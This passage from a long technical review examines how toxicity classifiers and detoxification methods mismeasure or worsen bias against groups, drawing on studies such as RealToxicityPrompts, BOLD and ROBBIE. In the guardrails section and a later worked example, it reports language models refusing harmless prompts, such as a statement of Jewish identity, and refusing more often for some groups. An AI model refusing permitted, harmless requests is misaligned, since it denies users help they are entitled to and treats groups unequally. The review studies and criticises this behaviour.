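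Group b: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59%

The benchmark would report no difference, while group b got much less protection from abuse.

Researchers can sometimes learn from a fairness test without knowing which labels are wrong. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) studies tools that predict reoffending but are trained on rearrest records, which may reflect where police look for crime. It examines what a fairness test can still show if researchers assume only a limit on how many labels are wrong. For Civil Comments, researchers would have to estimate a similar limit by relabelling a sample of comments about each group.

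### The ceiling that label errors create

Wrong labels can also make an accurate classifier look biased. Suppose a benchmark labels 400 comments about one group as toxic, but a larger panel of raters would reverse a quarter of those labels. A model that predicts the larger panel's judgments perfectly would call 100 of the comments non-toxic. The benchmark would count those 100 as mistakes, so the model would score 75%. If the larger panel would reverse only 5% of the toxic labels for another group, the same model would score 95% there. The labels would account for the entire 20-point gap, even though it would look like bias in the model.

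Most real models also make mistakes of their own. Let c be the share of these comments on which a model agrees with the larger panel, and r the share of labels that the larger panel would reverse. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the raters', its measured accuracy is

c(1 − r) + (1 − c)r

With c = 0.9 and r = 0.25, this is 70%, the same as the group-aware result in WILDS. A score of 70% could therefore come from a mediocre classifier tested against good labels or a good classifier tested against poor ones. The match doesn't show that a quarter of the WILDS labels are wrong.

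Koh and colleagues acknowledge that labels may be noisier for some groups and leave measuring this to future work. They also repeat the common but false claim that at least ten people reviewed each comment, so the labels are less reliable than the paper suggests.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, measured a related ceiling on Civil Comments, using individual people's opinions as the standard. Some raters had judged the same comment more than once. From these 100,696 repeat ratings, the team estimated how often a rating differed from the person's usual answer, and removed this inconsistency from the data. They then scored a hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority label. Its AUC was only 0.734 and its recall was 0.494, meaning that about half of individual "toxic" judgements were of comments that the majority had called non-toxic.

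The team also trained a real model, using the most popular design on the competition's discussion page. Its AUC was 0.973 against the gold labels and 0.726 against individual opinions. The second figure is within 0.01 of the imaginary classifier's result, so better predictions of the majority label could hardly increase the model's agreement with individual people.

### Whether flawed labels still rank methods correctly

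Defenders of imperfect benchmarks can reply that all methods are scored against the same labels, so the better method should still score higher. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* reports supporting evidence from image recognition, where accuracy figures did not carry over from one dataset to another but the ranking of models largely did, even on a dataset of noisy web images. The institute's page *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* also reports that when raters are unreliable, the best design for ranking models collects only one label per item, presumably because the money saved pays for more items.

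Measured accuracy equals r + (1 − 2r)c, where r is the share of labels that are wrong and c is the model's true accuracy. It rises with c whenever fewer than half the labels are wrong, so the better model still scores higher, although its lead shrinks. With r = 0.25, a true lead of four points would appear as two. This holds only if the models' mistakes are unrelated to the raters' mistakes.

Models trained on Civil Comments are unlikely to meet that condition, because their training labels came from the same process as the test labels. In the 400-comment example, a model that had learned the original raters' habits could score 100%, while the model that predicted the larger panel's judgments perfectly would score 75%. The benchmark would rank them in the wrong order, and adding test comments would make that order look more certain. Experiments that flip labels at random, like those in *Optimal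 Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, don't test for this problem, because random flips have no pattern for a model to learn.

Ordinary label errors can also change rankings. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates an average error rate of 3.3% across ten widely used test sets. When the researchers increased the share of mislabelled items, correcting the labels changed how some models ranked. They warn that the model with the highest measured accuracy is more likely to be the wrong choice when a dataset has many errors.

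A worst-group score depends on a single group. If one group's labels are much noisier than the rest, that group may determine the score for every method, and the score won't reflect improvements for the other seven identities. Which model looks fairest can also depend on the metric. *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* compared models trained on cleaner and noisier versions of Civil Comments and found that none was best on every fairness metric.

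The four classifiers in Goyal and colleagues' study directly test the reply. Perspective ranked first on Civil Comments, and the order of the four was exactly reversed on HateCheck. Some of the reversal may come from the change of task, since HateCheck measures hate speech, which is narrower than toxicity. Each pool also had only one model. But a researcher who chose among them by their Civil Comments score would have picked the one that did worst on HateCheck.

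## Detoxified language models: lower scores, worse service to some groups

Developers also use toxicity classifiers to detoxify language models, which means training or steering them so that their outputs get lower toxicity scores. In 2021, two teams tested whether detoxification also reduces demographic bias. In both experiments, toxicity scores fell but a measure of bias rose.

### How RealToxicityPrompts scores a model

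Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built *RealToxicityPrompts*, a test made from about 100,000 sentences on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They chose 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's scale, cut each one in half, and used the first half as a prompt. About 22,000 prompts score 0.5 or more and count as toxic, and the other 77,000 count as non-toxic.

A model continues each prompt 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time, and Perspective scores every continuation. The test reports two figures:

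- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

On non-toxic prompts, OpenAI's GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48%. This doesn't mean that half its continuations were toxic. If each continuation has a chance p of reaching 0.5, the chance that at least one of 25 does is

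1 − (1 − p)^25

and a p of only 2.6% is enough to give 48%.

Counting the worst of 25 attempts makes sense for a developer who worries about rare toxic outputs, but it magnifies the classifier's mistakes. In the first section's example, the classifier wrongly flags 8% of harmless texts about group a and 2% of those about group b. If its errors are independent, a model that never writes anything toxic will have a toxicity probability of 88% for group a and 40% for group b.

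Perspective is also less reliable on machine-written text. Gehman and colleagues compared its scores with their own judgements and found a correlation of 0.83 on 100 web documents but only 0.65 on 100 texts generated by GPT-2.

### Ways to lower the score

Some detoxification methods change a model's training data. A developer can delete documents that a classifier scores above a toxicity threshold and train a model on the rest, or further train an existing model on text judged non-toxic.

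Other methods leave the model unchanged and intervene while it writes. A word filter sets the probability of every word on a list to zero. Vocabulary shifting raises the probability of words associated with non-toxic text. PPLM ("plug and play language models") nudges the model's internal state towards text that a small toxicity classifier rates as harmless. GeDi uses a second, smaller language model to adjust each word's probability. An output filter has the model write several continuations and returns the one with the lowest toxicity score.

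Gehman and colleagues tried several of these on GPT-2:

| Method | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 48% |
| Word filter | 81% | 43% |
| Vocabulary shifting | 80% | 39% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 59% | 23% |
| PPLM | 49% | 17% |

PPLM's lead may not be real. It took 14 seconds to generate each continuation, so the team sampled only 10 per prompt instead of 25, and a smaller sample is less likely to include a toxic continuation.

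### Fewer toxic outputs, but more false alarms among those flagged

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They trained new versions without the documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The strictest threshold left 22% of the documents. They also tested PPLM and an output filter that used a BERT classifier trained on Civil Comments.

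On non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability fell from 44% to 17% with the strictest data filter and to 5% with the output filter alone. Combining all three methods brought it to 1%. On toxic prompts, the combination cut it from 87% to 8%.

Human raters, like Perspective, found the detoxified models less toxic on average. But they often disagreed with Perspective about the continuations it scored above 0.75, and after the strongest detoxification treatments, most of these were false positives. Of the most strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

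Part of this effect would occur even if the classifier's error rates stayed the same. If it flags 80% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones, and 3% of texts are toxic, then 55% of the texts it flags are toxic. If detoxification cuts the toxic share to 0.3%, only 11% of the flagged texts are toxic. A developer who keeps lowering the score after that will mostly teach the model to avoid harmless phrases that the classifier flags.

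### The loss in modelling quality

Welbl and colleagues measured how well each model predicted existing text. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

L = −(1/n) · Σ ln P(token i | earlier tokens)

A lower loss means better predictions. The strictest data filter raised the loss to roughly that of an unfiltered model about a third the size. Even on documents that Perspective scored below 0.1, the loss rose by 0.17.

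Filtering raised the model's loss more for some groups than for others. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, the loss rose more for the sentences about women, and more for sentences about marginalised ethnic groups than for those about European Americans. The largest rise was for Hispanic Americans, although the original model had predicted text about them best. The toxicity of the sentences themselves can hardly explain these differences, since they came from an encyclopedia. The original model already had a higher loss on tweets in African American English (AAE) than on tweets in white-aligned English, 5.53 against 4.77, and filtering widened the gap.

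The team also used tweets in both dialects as prompts. The table compares the original model with the most strictly filtered one.

| Measure | AAE prompts | White-aligned prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability, original | 72% | 59% |
| Toxicity probability, filtered | 22% | 14% |
| Average human toxicity rating (0–1), original | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Average human toxicity rating (0–1), filtered | 0.02 | 0.04 |

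By Perspective's scores, AAE prompts drew more toxic replies both before and after filtering. Human raters saw no clear difference between the dialects, though with 100 replies per cell they could have missed a small one. The measures also differ, because toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25 replies and the human figure is an average. By both measures, filtering made replies to AAE speakers less toxic, but the filtered model also predicted their language less well.

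A small rise in loss does not rule out serious bias. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter gives every text at least a chance ε of passing, the loss per token on a text of n tokens can rise by no more than

−(1/n) · ln ε

If a filter rejected 99% of texts about women and nothing else, it could make such texts up to 100 times rarer, but the loss on a 100-token text would rise by at most 0.046 per token.

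### Dialect and identity words in GPT-2

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) detoxified GPT-2 in four ways: further training, PPLM, GeDi and an output filter. All four used Civil Comments as training data. To avoid unclear cases, the team dropped comments that between 10% and 50% of raters had called toxic. Most comments had four raters, so a single toxic vote was enough to exclude one. This probably removed many harmless comments about gay people or Muslims, leaving even fewer examples that used words like "gay" or "Muslim" harmlessly.

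The team tested the models on non-toxic tweets in AAE, the same tweets in white-aligned English, and 1,000 tweets containing identity words such as "gay" or "Muslim". They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so higher is worse. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets with identity words. Perspective had selected the non-toxic tweets, so the test left out harmless tweets that it wrongly flags and may have understated the damage.

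GeDi's setting ω controls the strength of detoxification. Without detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on white-aligned English. At the strongest setting tested, the ratio was almost 400. The ratio can grow this fast because GeDi multiplies each word's probability by the second model's estimate that the text is non-toxic, raised to the power ω. If that estimate is 0.9 for one word and 0.6 for another, the second word's probability relative to the first falls by a third when ω is 1 and by a factor of 58 when ω is 10.

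A few words with almost no probability can dominate perplexity, so human ratings are a more practical measure. Crowdworkers compared continuations from the detoxified models with GPT-2's own, using 50 prompts in each dialect. Every method reduced toxicity, but quality usually fell too, and relevance to the topic, fluency and style all fell more on AAE prompts. Workers chose GeDi's continuation as more on topic half as often for AAE prompts as for white-aligned ones. For one AAE tweet about confronting a man, the continuation was "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". With so few prompts, the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

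### How false positives become missing text

Detoxification removes whatever the classifier flags, including its false positives. A developer who starts with the 1,000 texts about each group from the first section's example and deletes everything the classifier flags gets this result:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts removed | 24 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Harmless texts removed | 78 of 970 | 19 of 970 |
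| Toxic share of the remaining texts | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Flag rate of the remaining texts | 0% | 0% |

The filtered data are much less toxic, and the classifier's flag rate no longer differs between the groups. But group a has lost four times as many harmless texts, so a model trained on the remaining data will have less material about that group. The flag rate can't show this loss when the same classifier both filters and evaluates the data. Hartmann and colleagues criticise this circularity in research that relies on Perspective.

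Steering a model while it writes has a similar effect. If the classifier has learned to associate "gay" with toxicity, PPLM and GeDi make the model less likely to use the word in friendly sentences as well as hostile ones, and stronger steering increases this effect.

A lower toxicity score therefore doesn't show that a model is less biased. Detoxification doesn't necessarily harm marginalised groups, though, because the harm depends on how uneven the classifier's errors are across groups and how much text the method removes. Welbl and colleagues think less biased classifiers might avoid the trade-off.

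Removing toxic text can also reduce some kinds of bias. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, trained a small BERT-like model on a corpus in which classifiers had marked about 3.4% of the sentences as toxic or hateful. When they removed those sentences, the model chose stereotyped sentences over their opposites less often. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences hurt general performance equally but reduced stereotyping less, so the smaller corpus alone can't explain the result. This is compatible with the 2021 experiments, because a model can show less stereotyping and still get worse at reading a dialect. The researchers recommend confirming such findings on larger models.

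Developers can also leave some toxic text in the training data and detoxify the model later. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, a 2025 study, found that models trained with some toxic text produced more of it at first but were easier to detoxify. Too much toxic text in the training data could weaken this advantage.

### Newer data filters

Later audits show that the side effects vary greatly between filters. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to web text that mentioned people of known gender and origin. The word list used to build C4, mostly sexual terms, removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A classifier trained on Jigsaw data removed 0.9% and 0.3%, respectively. Perspective, at a threshold of 0.8, removed 0.13% and 0.11%, a difference of four or five mentions of women in an average sample.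 Welbl's strictest filter, by contrast, had discarded 78% of all documents.

Even the larger gaps may partly reflect what the text was about. Across the word lists and toxicity classifiers, the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed was pornographic actor. Filters for writing quality removed far more, between 11% and 45% of mentions, and affected men more than women.

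For dialect, the evidence of harm is stronger for word lists than for newer classifiers. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Data Caricatures* that C4's word list removed 37% of the documents that an automatic detector identified as African American English (AAE), compared with 8% of all documents. They also tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity or quality, and 13 were more likely to remove AAE than white-aligned English.

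The second result depends on the detector, since a text counted as AAE only if the detector scored it at least 0.8. When AAE-speaking raters read C4 texts with scores that high, they found features of the dialect in fewer than a third. Many of the misidentified texts were lists of search terms or artists' names, which a quality filter might reasonably remove.

### Guardrails and instruction-trained models

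Chatbot developers now often use guardrails, separate models that check prompts and replies for harmful content. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared three guardrails with four data filters. The table shows how often some of these systems flagged sentences that mentioned cisgender or transgender people.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender |
|---|---|---|
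| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Classifier trained on Jigsaw data | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

All three guardrails flagged transgender mentions more often, but the Jigsaw-trained classifier did not. The rates are high because the team calculated them only on sentences that at least one data filter had already flagged. This selection may also have widened the gap. If the word list selected more sexual content among the transgender mentions than among the others, a guardrail that flags sexual content would flag more of them even if the identity itself had no effect.

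In a sample of 500 sentences, two raters would have kept 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often guardrails are wrong on ordinary text.

Models trained to follow instructions can also refuse harmless prompts. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, refused to answer "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" because a reply might seem discriminatory. This closely resembles the old problem with "I am a gay man", except that the user is denied an answer rather than having a comment removed. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared refusal rates for prompts that differed only in the group named. Among nationalities, models refused most often when the prompt named Mexicans, and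 among genders they refused least often when it named men. No sexual orientation had a consistently high refusal rate.

Bias can enter earlier, through the reward models that score candidate replies during training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on prompts and replies that software had converted into African American English (AAE). The models' agreement with the preferred answers fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. All 17 scored the white-aligned versions higher than the converted ones.

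Awkward conversion may partly explain that preference. On human-written pairs of texts, nine models scored AAE significantly higher and six scored white-aligned English significantly higher. These texts had no prompt, which is unusual input for a reward model, so neither test establishes how the models score real conversations in AAE.

*The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Pavasovic and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the 2021 design because it compares models across stages of training. It examined 16 models and found that training on human preferences may amplify the base models' existing stigmatising language about transgender and non-binary people. Popular bias benchmarks, which mostly test differences between men and women, failed to detect these harms.

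## Comparing the toxicity of model outputs about different groups

To test a language model for bias, researchers often give it prompts about different groups, score what it writes for toxicity, and treat a difference in scores as bias. Amazon researchers built BOLD, a widely used set of prompts for such tests. The research lab Cohere For AI ran a similar test on its multilingual model Aya.

### BOLD, from prompt to number

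*BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) uses the openings of 23,679 sentences from English Wikipedia about 43 groups, defined by profession, gender, race, religion or political ideology. A model has to continue each opening, which is six to nine words long (for example, "Over the years, Isaac Hayes was able").

The team gave the prompts to GPT-2, BERT and three versions of CTRL, a model that can imitate different kinds of web text. A classifier trained on comments from an earlier Jigsaw competition scored their outputs. A text counted as toxic if the classifier gave it any of six labels, such as insult or threat. Before scoring, the team replaced people's names with "Person" and the names of religions with "XYZ", so the names themselves could not affect the scores.

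The 7,657 race prompts gave these results:

| Prompts about | Toxic texts | Texts with negative sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 0.297% | 8.2% |
| European Americans | 0.193% | 7.5% |
| Hispanic and Latino Americans | 0.162% | 7.0% |
| Asian Americans | 0.077% | 4.9% |

Dhamala and colleagues read this as evidence of bias against African Americans. The differences are statistically significant, but they come from very few toxic texts. The figures appear to combine the output of all five models with the original Wikipedia sentences, about 46,000 texts in total. Even if every group had the highest rate in the table, fewer than 140 would be toxic. Six texts share each opening, so the texts are not independent and the significance test probably overstates the certainty. The religion results are even weaker, because the highest toxic share, 0.574% for atheism, came from only one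 or two texts.

The groups may also differ in ways unrelated to the models. All the gender prompts are about actors, so a difference in profession can't explain a gap between men and women. The team describes no such control for the race prompts. If one group's prompts include more people known for crimes or political fights, a model that treats everyone alike could still write harsher text about that group.

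To check the classifier, crowdworkers judged 152 texts from the gender prompts. The classifier flagged 67% of the texts they found toxic and wrongly flagged 11% of the others. The 11% rate can't apply to the whole collection, where the classifier flagged fewer than 0.5% of texts. The sample covered the full range of scores, so it must have contained a far larger share of doubtful cases than the whole collection. The check included no race prompts, so it can't show whether the classifier's errors were equal for the four groups in the table.

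### Aya and the effect of repeated attempts

Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Model*, had the model complete each of 28 prompts, such as "All Black women are", 800 times. Perspective scored the completions, and those above 0.5 counted as toxic. They also translated the prompts into six other languages. For each prompt, they looked at the highest score and at whether any completion was toxic.

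In English, Aya's text about Asian people, white men and Indian men tended to be more toxic than that of mT0x, a comparison model. In the other languages, Aya's highest toxicity scores were lower on average than mT0x's.

As with RealToxicityPrompts, these figures depend on the number of completions sampled. The HELM benchmark uses five per prompt, according to *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). If one completion in 1,000 is toxic, the chance of finding at least one toxic completion is 0.5% with five samples and 55% with Aya's 800, so the toxicity probabilities from the two tests can't be compared.

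In a separate test with ordinary prompts, all the models seemed more toxic in German and Portuguese than in other languages. Üstün and colleagues warn that Perspective may cause this difference, and cite the finding by Nogara's team that it scores German text too high.

### What other developers conceded

*Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its model Gopher, similarly warns that toxicity classifiers give higher scores to harmless mentions of some groups, and that relying on them too heavily can introduce new biases. DeepMind used Perspective to measure Gopher's overall toxicity, but used sentiment to compare its outputs about different groups.

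Even for sentiment, the paper argues that equal scores may be the wrong goal, because forcing them for all countries "might erase historical and political context". For example, Gopher often used words such as "flee" and "escape" when describing Syria, which made the text negative. The same objection applies to toxicity, since an honest description of a war may include threats, slurs and killings.

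The developers also found that small choices could change a bias result. When they tested which gender Gopher associated with various occupations, changing "was" to "is" in the prompt altered the trend.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* acknowledges that it lacks a precise definition of toxicity. It uses one measure for many different tasks, from summarising news to answering questions, and so cannot adapt the definition to each. It uses Perspective rather than newer classifiers because other researchers had already studied Perspective's faults. In one of the paper's examples, a model continued a sentence about the father of Caspar Weinberger, a US defence secretary, with "son of an immigrant grocer", and Perspective wrongly marked the continuation as toxic.

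HELM measures bias separately from toxicity, as a pattern across many texts. In an example from *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022), the sentence "he was a doctor" harms nobody, but a model that makes nearly every doctor a man may reinforce a stereotype. Each sentence about a male doctor would get a low toxicity score.

Some developers have supplemented toxicity scores with other evidence. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021) reports Perspective scores but notes that the classifier wrongly flags identity terms and African American English, so three people also rated each output from 1 to 5 for how well it matched a written description of the desired behaviour.

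### Measures designed to detect bias

HELM's measure of stereotyping counts how often words for men and women appear together with words such as "mathematician". The score for one occupation is

½ · ( |share of female words − ½| + |share of male words − ½| )

In the paper's example, "mathematician" appears with male words three times and with female words once. These shares of 75% and 25% give a score of 0.25. Equal shares would give 0, and mentioning only one gender would give 0.5. The example sentences are about winning a Fields Medal and preparing a lecture, so their toxicity should be close to zero. The researchers warn that such counts can mislead because writers tend to state a person's gender when it is unexpected and omit it otherwise.

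Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, proposed a measure called regard, which rates how a text makes readers see the group it mentions. A text can have positive, neutral or negative regard. This differs from sentiment, as two of their examples show. "XYZ" stands for the group:

| Sentence | Sentiment | Regard for XYZ |
|---|---|---|
| XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy. | Positive | Negative |
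| XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone. | Negative | Positive |

To build a regard classifier, the team had language models complete sentences such as "The woman worked as". They replaced each group's name with "XYZ", had three people label each text, and kept 302 labelled texts. A BERT classifier trained on some of these agreed with the labels about 78% of the time. The final test had only 30 texts, so the margin of error is about 15 percentage points.

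A standard sentiment tool was a poor substitute for human judgements of regard. Its scores had a correlation of 0.69 with those judgements for texts about how people viewed someone and 0.54 for texts about jobs. Job descriptions are often neutral in tone even when readers look down on the job.

The team then generated 500 GPT-2 texts for each group on each of the two topics. Texts about Black people and gay people had negative regard more often than those about white and straight people on both topics. Texts about men scored worse than texts about women on reputation but better on jobs, where GPT-2 often described women as prostitutes. An average over both topics could have hidden these gender differences.

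Regard is closer than toxicity to what people mean by bias, but the regard classifier can also make more mistakes for one group than for another. The error-rate formula from the first section applies to it in the same way.

Dhamala and colleagues also scored the BOLD texts for regard. GPT-2's texts had negative regard 30.6% of the time for African Americans and 30.3% for European Americans. The gap between the two groups was no more than 0.9 percentage points for any model, compared with 1.3 points for the original Wikipedia sentences. The models' texts about the two groups therefore differed little in regard, although those about African Americans looked about one and a half times as bad when measured by toxicity.

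### Whether the measures agree

Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, tested how much a bias result depends on the choice of measure. They had OpenAI's GPT-3 continue prompts about women and men, using BOLD's gender prompts and a set of simple templates such as "The woman is the most". They then scored the texts in several ways and divided the average score for women by the average for men. In the table, a toxicity ratio above 1 is worse for women, while a regard or sentiment ratio above 1 is better for women.

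| Measure | BOLD prompts | Template prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, by Detoxify | 1.83 | 1.22 |
| Toxicity, by Perspective | 0.85 | 1.30 |
| Regard | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| Sentiment, by VADER | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| Sentiment, by DistilBERT | 0.98 | 1.39 |

On the BOLD prompts, Detoxify rated the texts about women 83% more toxic than those about men, while Perspective rated them 15% less toxic. Both classifiers were trained on Jigsaw's data, so even closely related tools can give opposite results about which group a model treats worse. On the template prompts, both rated the texts about women more toxic, but regard scores were almost the same for both groups.

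The length of the text affected the results too. With GPT-2 and Detoxify, the ratio for women was 1.07 after 10 new tokens and 1.43 after 50. The results also depended on how many completions the researchers counted. Texts about Hispanic and Latino Americans scored 1.32 times as high as those about European Americans when the researchers used only the most toxic of 20 completions for each prompt, but 1.05 times as high when they used the ten most toxic.

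Very small scores make such ratios unstable. If the average was 0.010 for men, a ratio of 1.83 would mean an average of about 0.018 for women, a difference that few readers would notice. The texts about Sikhism scored 18 times as high as those about Hinduism at one length and 3.8 times as high at another, and BOLD has only 12 prompts about Hinduism. A ratio of 2 also suggests twice as much harm, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's scores don't correspond to severity.

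Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *ROBBIE*, compared tests across models from five families. For each test, they calculated a bias score, the share of groups that may get toxic or negative texts more often than the model's average. These are four of the models:

| Model | BOLD (toxicity) | AdvPromptSet (toxicity) | Regard, 6 groups | HolisticBiasR (regard, over 700 identity terms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
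| OPT-175B | 84% | 67% | 50% | 85% |
| GPT-2 small | 76% | 79% | 50% | 69% |
| BLOOM 3B | 72% | 67% | 83% | 63% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 52% | 75% | 33% | 65% |

OPT-175B had the worst score of all the models on BOLD, GPT-2 small on AdvPromptSet and BLOOM 3B on the six-group regard test. AdvPromptSet consists of sentences from Jigsaw's comment collections, including Civil Comments. The team used the same toxicity classifier for AdvPromptSet and BOLD, but the two bias scores had a correlation of only 0.04 across the paper's 17 sets of results, so changing the prompts was enough to change the ranking. BOLD had a higher correlation with HolisticBiasR, 0.50, although that test measures regard rather than toxicity.

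Part of the disagreement may be noise, because the team's bias score counts a group if the upper end of the confidence interval for the group's rate is above the model's average. A group could therefore count because its rate was high or because there was too little data to rule that out. The largest GPT-2 model wrote toxic text for only 0.35% of BOLD prompts, but 72% of groups counted.

Suppose that a model had exactly this rate for every group and that one group had 1,000 texts. That group would have three or four toxic texts on average. The upper end of its interval would be above 0.35% if it had two or more toxic texts, which would happen about 86% of the time. A model with the same toxicity rate for every group could therefore get a high bias score on this test.

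The ranking of groups can also change depending on whether the prompts are toxic. When harmless AdvPromptSet prompts mentioned both Asian people and women, the largest GPT-2 model gave toxic continuations 6.7% of the time, compared with 11.6% for prompts that mentioned white people and men. With toxic prompts, the rates were 58.6% for Asian people and women and 49.7% for white people and men. Only 29 toxic prompts mentioned Asian people and women, so the second gap could be due to chance.

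Some patterns were more consistent. In the HolisticBiasR results for race and ethnicity, all five models the team compared had at least one Hispanic or Latino term among the five terms with the most negative regard. But "white" was also among those five for two models.

A change can also lower average toxicity without making treatment more equal, or make treatment more equal while raising toxicity. The team tried adding an automatically chosen string of words to GPT-2's prompts to steer it away from biased text. On prompts from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minorities, the share of toxic outputs rose from 11.9% to 17.2%, while the bias score fell from 71% to 57%. Someone who read only the toxicity figure would conclude that the method had made bias worse.

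### A gap without bias

Suppose a user asks a model for news about a mosque where a shooting took place and a church that held a fundraising concert. An accurate report about the mosque may quote the attacker's threats, so it will probably get a much higher toxicity score than the report about the church. Leaving out the attack to equalise the scores would do the Muslim community a disservice.

Akyürek and colleagues found a similar problem in real test results. GPT-2 continued a prompt about a bride with a sentence in which a man rapes her, and Detoxify gave it a toxicity score of 0.98. The sentence is disturbing, but the woman is the victim and it doesn't insult her. Another prompt, about "the ladies", led to a text that called a man a fool, and its score of 0.88 still counted towards the toxicity of texts about women.

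A researcher can look for such cases by recording whom each toxic passage attacks. Masking the group's name, as Dhamala and colleagues did, doesn't solve this problem, because the violent words remain.

### Bias without a gap

A stereotype can be polite, like the job references in the first section. "Asian students are naturally gifted at maths" is even a compliment, but anyone who says it is still judging individuals by their race.

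Refusals can hide bias too, since a polite refusal gets a low toxicity score. Imagine that a model gets 1,000 questions about each of two groups:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 0 | 400 |
| Questions answered | 1,000 | 600 |
| Toxic answers | 20 | 18 |
| Toxic share of answers | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Toxic share of all replies | 2.0% | 1.8% |

The model refuses 40% of the questions about group b, and its answers to the rest are toxic more often than its answers about group a. The toxicity rate across all replies is still slightly lower for group b, because refusals count as non-toxic replies. Reporting refusals separately would reveal both problems.

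A classifier's errors can also hide a difference between groups by making their scores equal. Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts about each of two groups, and the texts about group a are more hostile. The classifier misses much of this hostility because it is often indirect. The classifier also associates group b's name with insults, so it wrongly flags harmless texts about that group more often.

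| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts | 50 | 20 |
| Toxic texts flagged | 30 (60%) | 16 (80%) |
| Harmless texts flagged | about 10 (1.0%) | about 24 (2.4%) |
| Flag rate | 4.0% | 4.0% |

The language model writes toxic text about group a two and a half times as often as about group b, but the classifier flags text about both groups at the same rate. If the classifier's developer then reduced the false alarms about group b to 1.0%, the flag rate for that group would fall to 2.6%, and a gap would appear even though the language model had not changed.

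### What toxicity scores can do when toxic text is rare

BOLD remains in use despite these problems. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey of bias tests, still presents it as a way to study how models treat different groups, but warns that it covers only English and may inherit biases from Wikipedia. Evaluation software also makes toxicity scoring easy to run. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024) describes a toolkit with built-in classifiers, one of them trained on Jigsaw's competition data, and cautions that these classifiers are unlikely to detect toxicity in every context.

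But the results from 2021 to 2023 don't directly apply to current chatbots. Esiobu and colleagues tested only base models, which had not been trained on human feedback, and they note that such training can reduce toxicity dramatically. The studies of refusals in the previous section show that it can also make models refuse more often, so a low toxicity score is less informative than it was for a model that always continued the text.

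Comparing groups gets harder as toxic text becomes rarer. Suppose a model writes toxic text 0.1% of the time about one group and 0.2% of the time about another. Even with a perfect classifier, a researcher would need about 23,500 independent texts per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. BOLD has less than a third that many race prompts for all groups combined. A real classifier could create a gap of the same size if its false-positive rates for the two groups differed by only 0.1 percentage points.

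A small test that finds no toxic texts is also weak evidence of safety. If none of 1,000 independent outputs is toxic, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a service that produces a million replies a day would produce about 3,000 toxic ones.

A classifier is more useful for finding outputs for people to read. Suppose that 50 of 100,000 outputs are toxic, and that the classifier catches 67% of them, as in the BOLD check, and wrongly flags 0.2% of the rest. It will flag about 233 outputs, of which 33 or 34 are toxic. People can read these in a few hours and record which group each one attacks, if any. A random sample of 233 outputs would probably contain no toxic ones.

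This screening still misses a third of the toxic texts in the example, and it may miss more for some groups than for others. Reading a random sample of unflagged texts about each group would reveal any large differences in what the classifier misses, as well as refusals and polite stereotypes, which it was not designed to detect.

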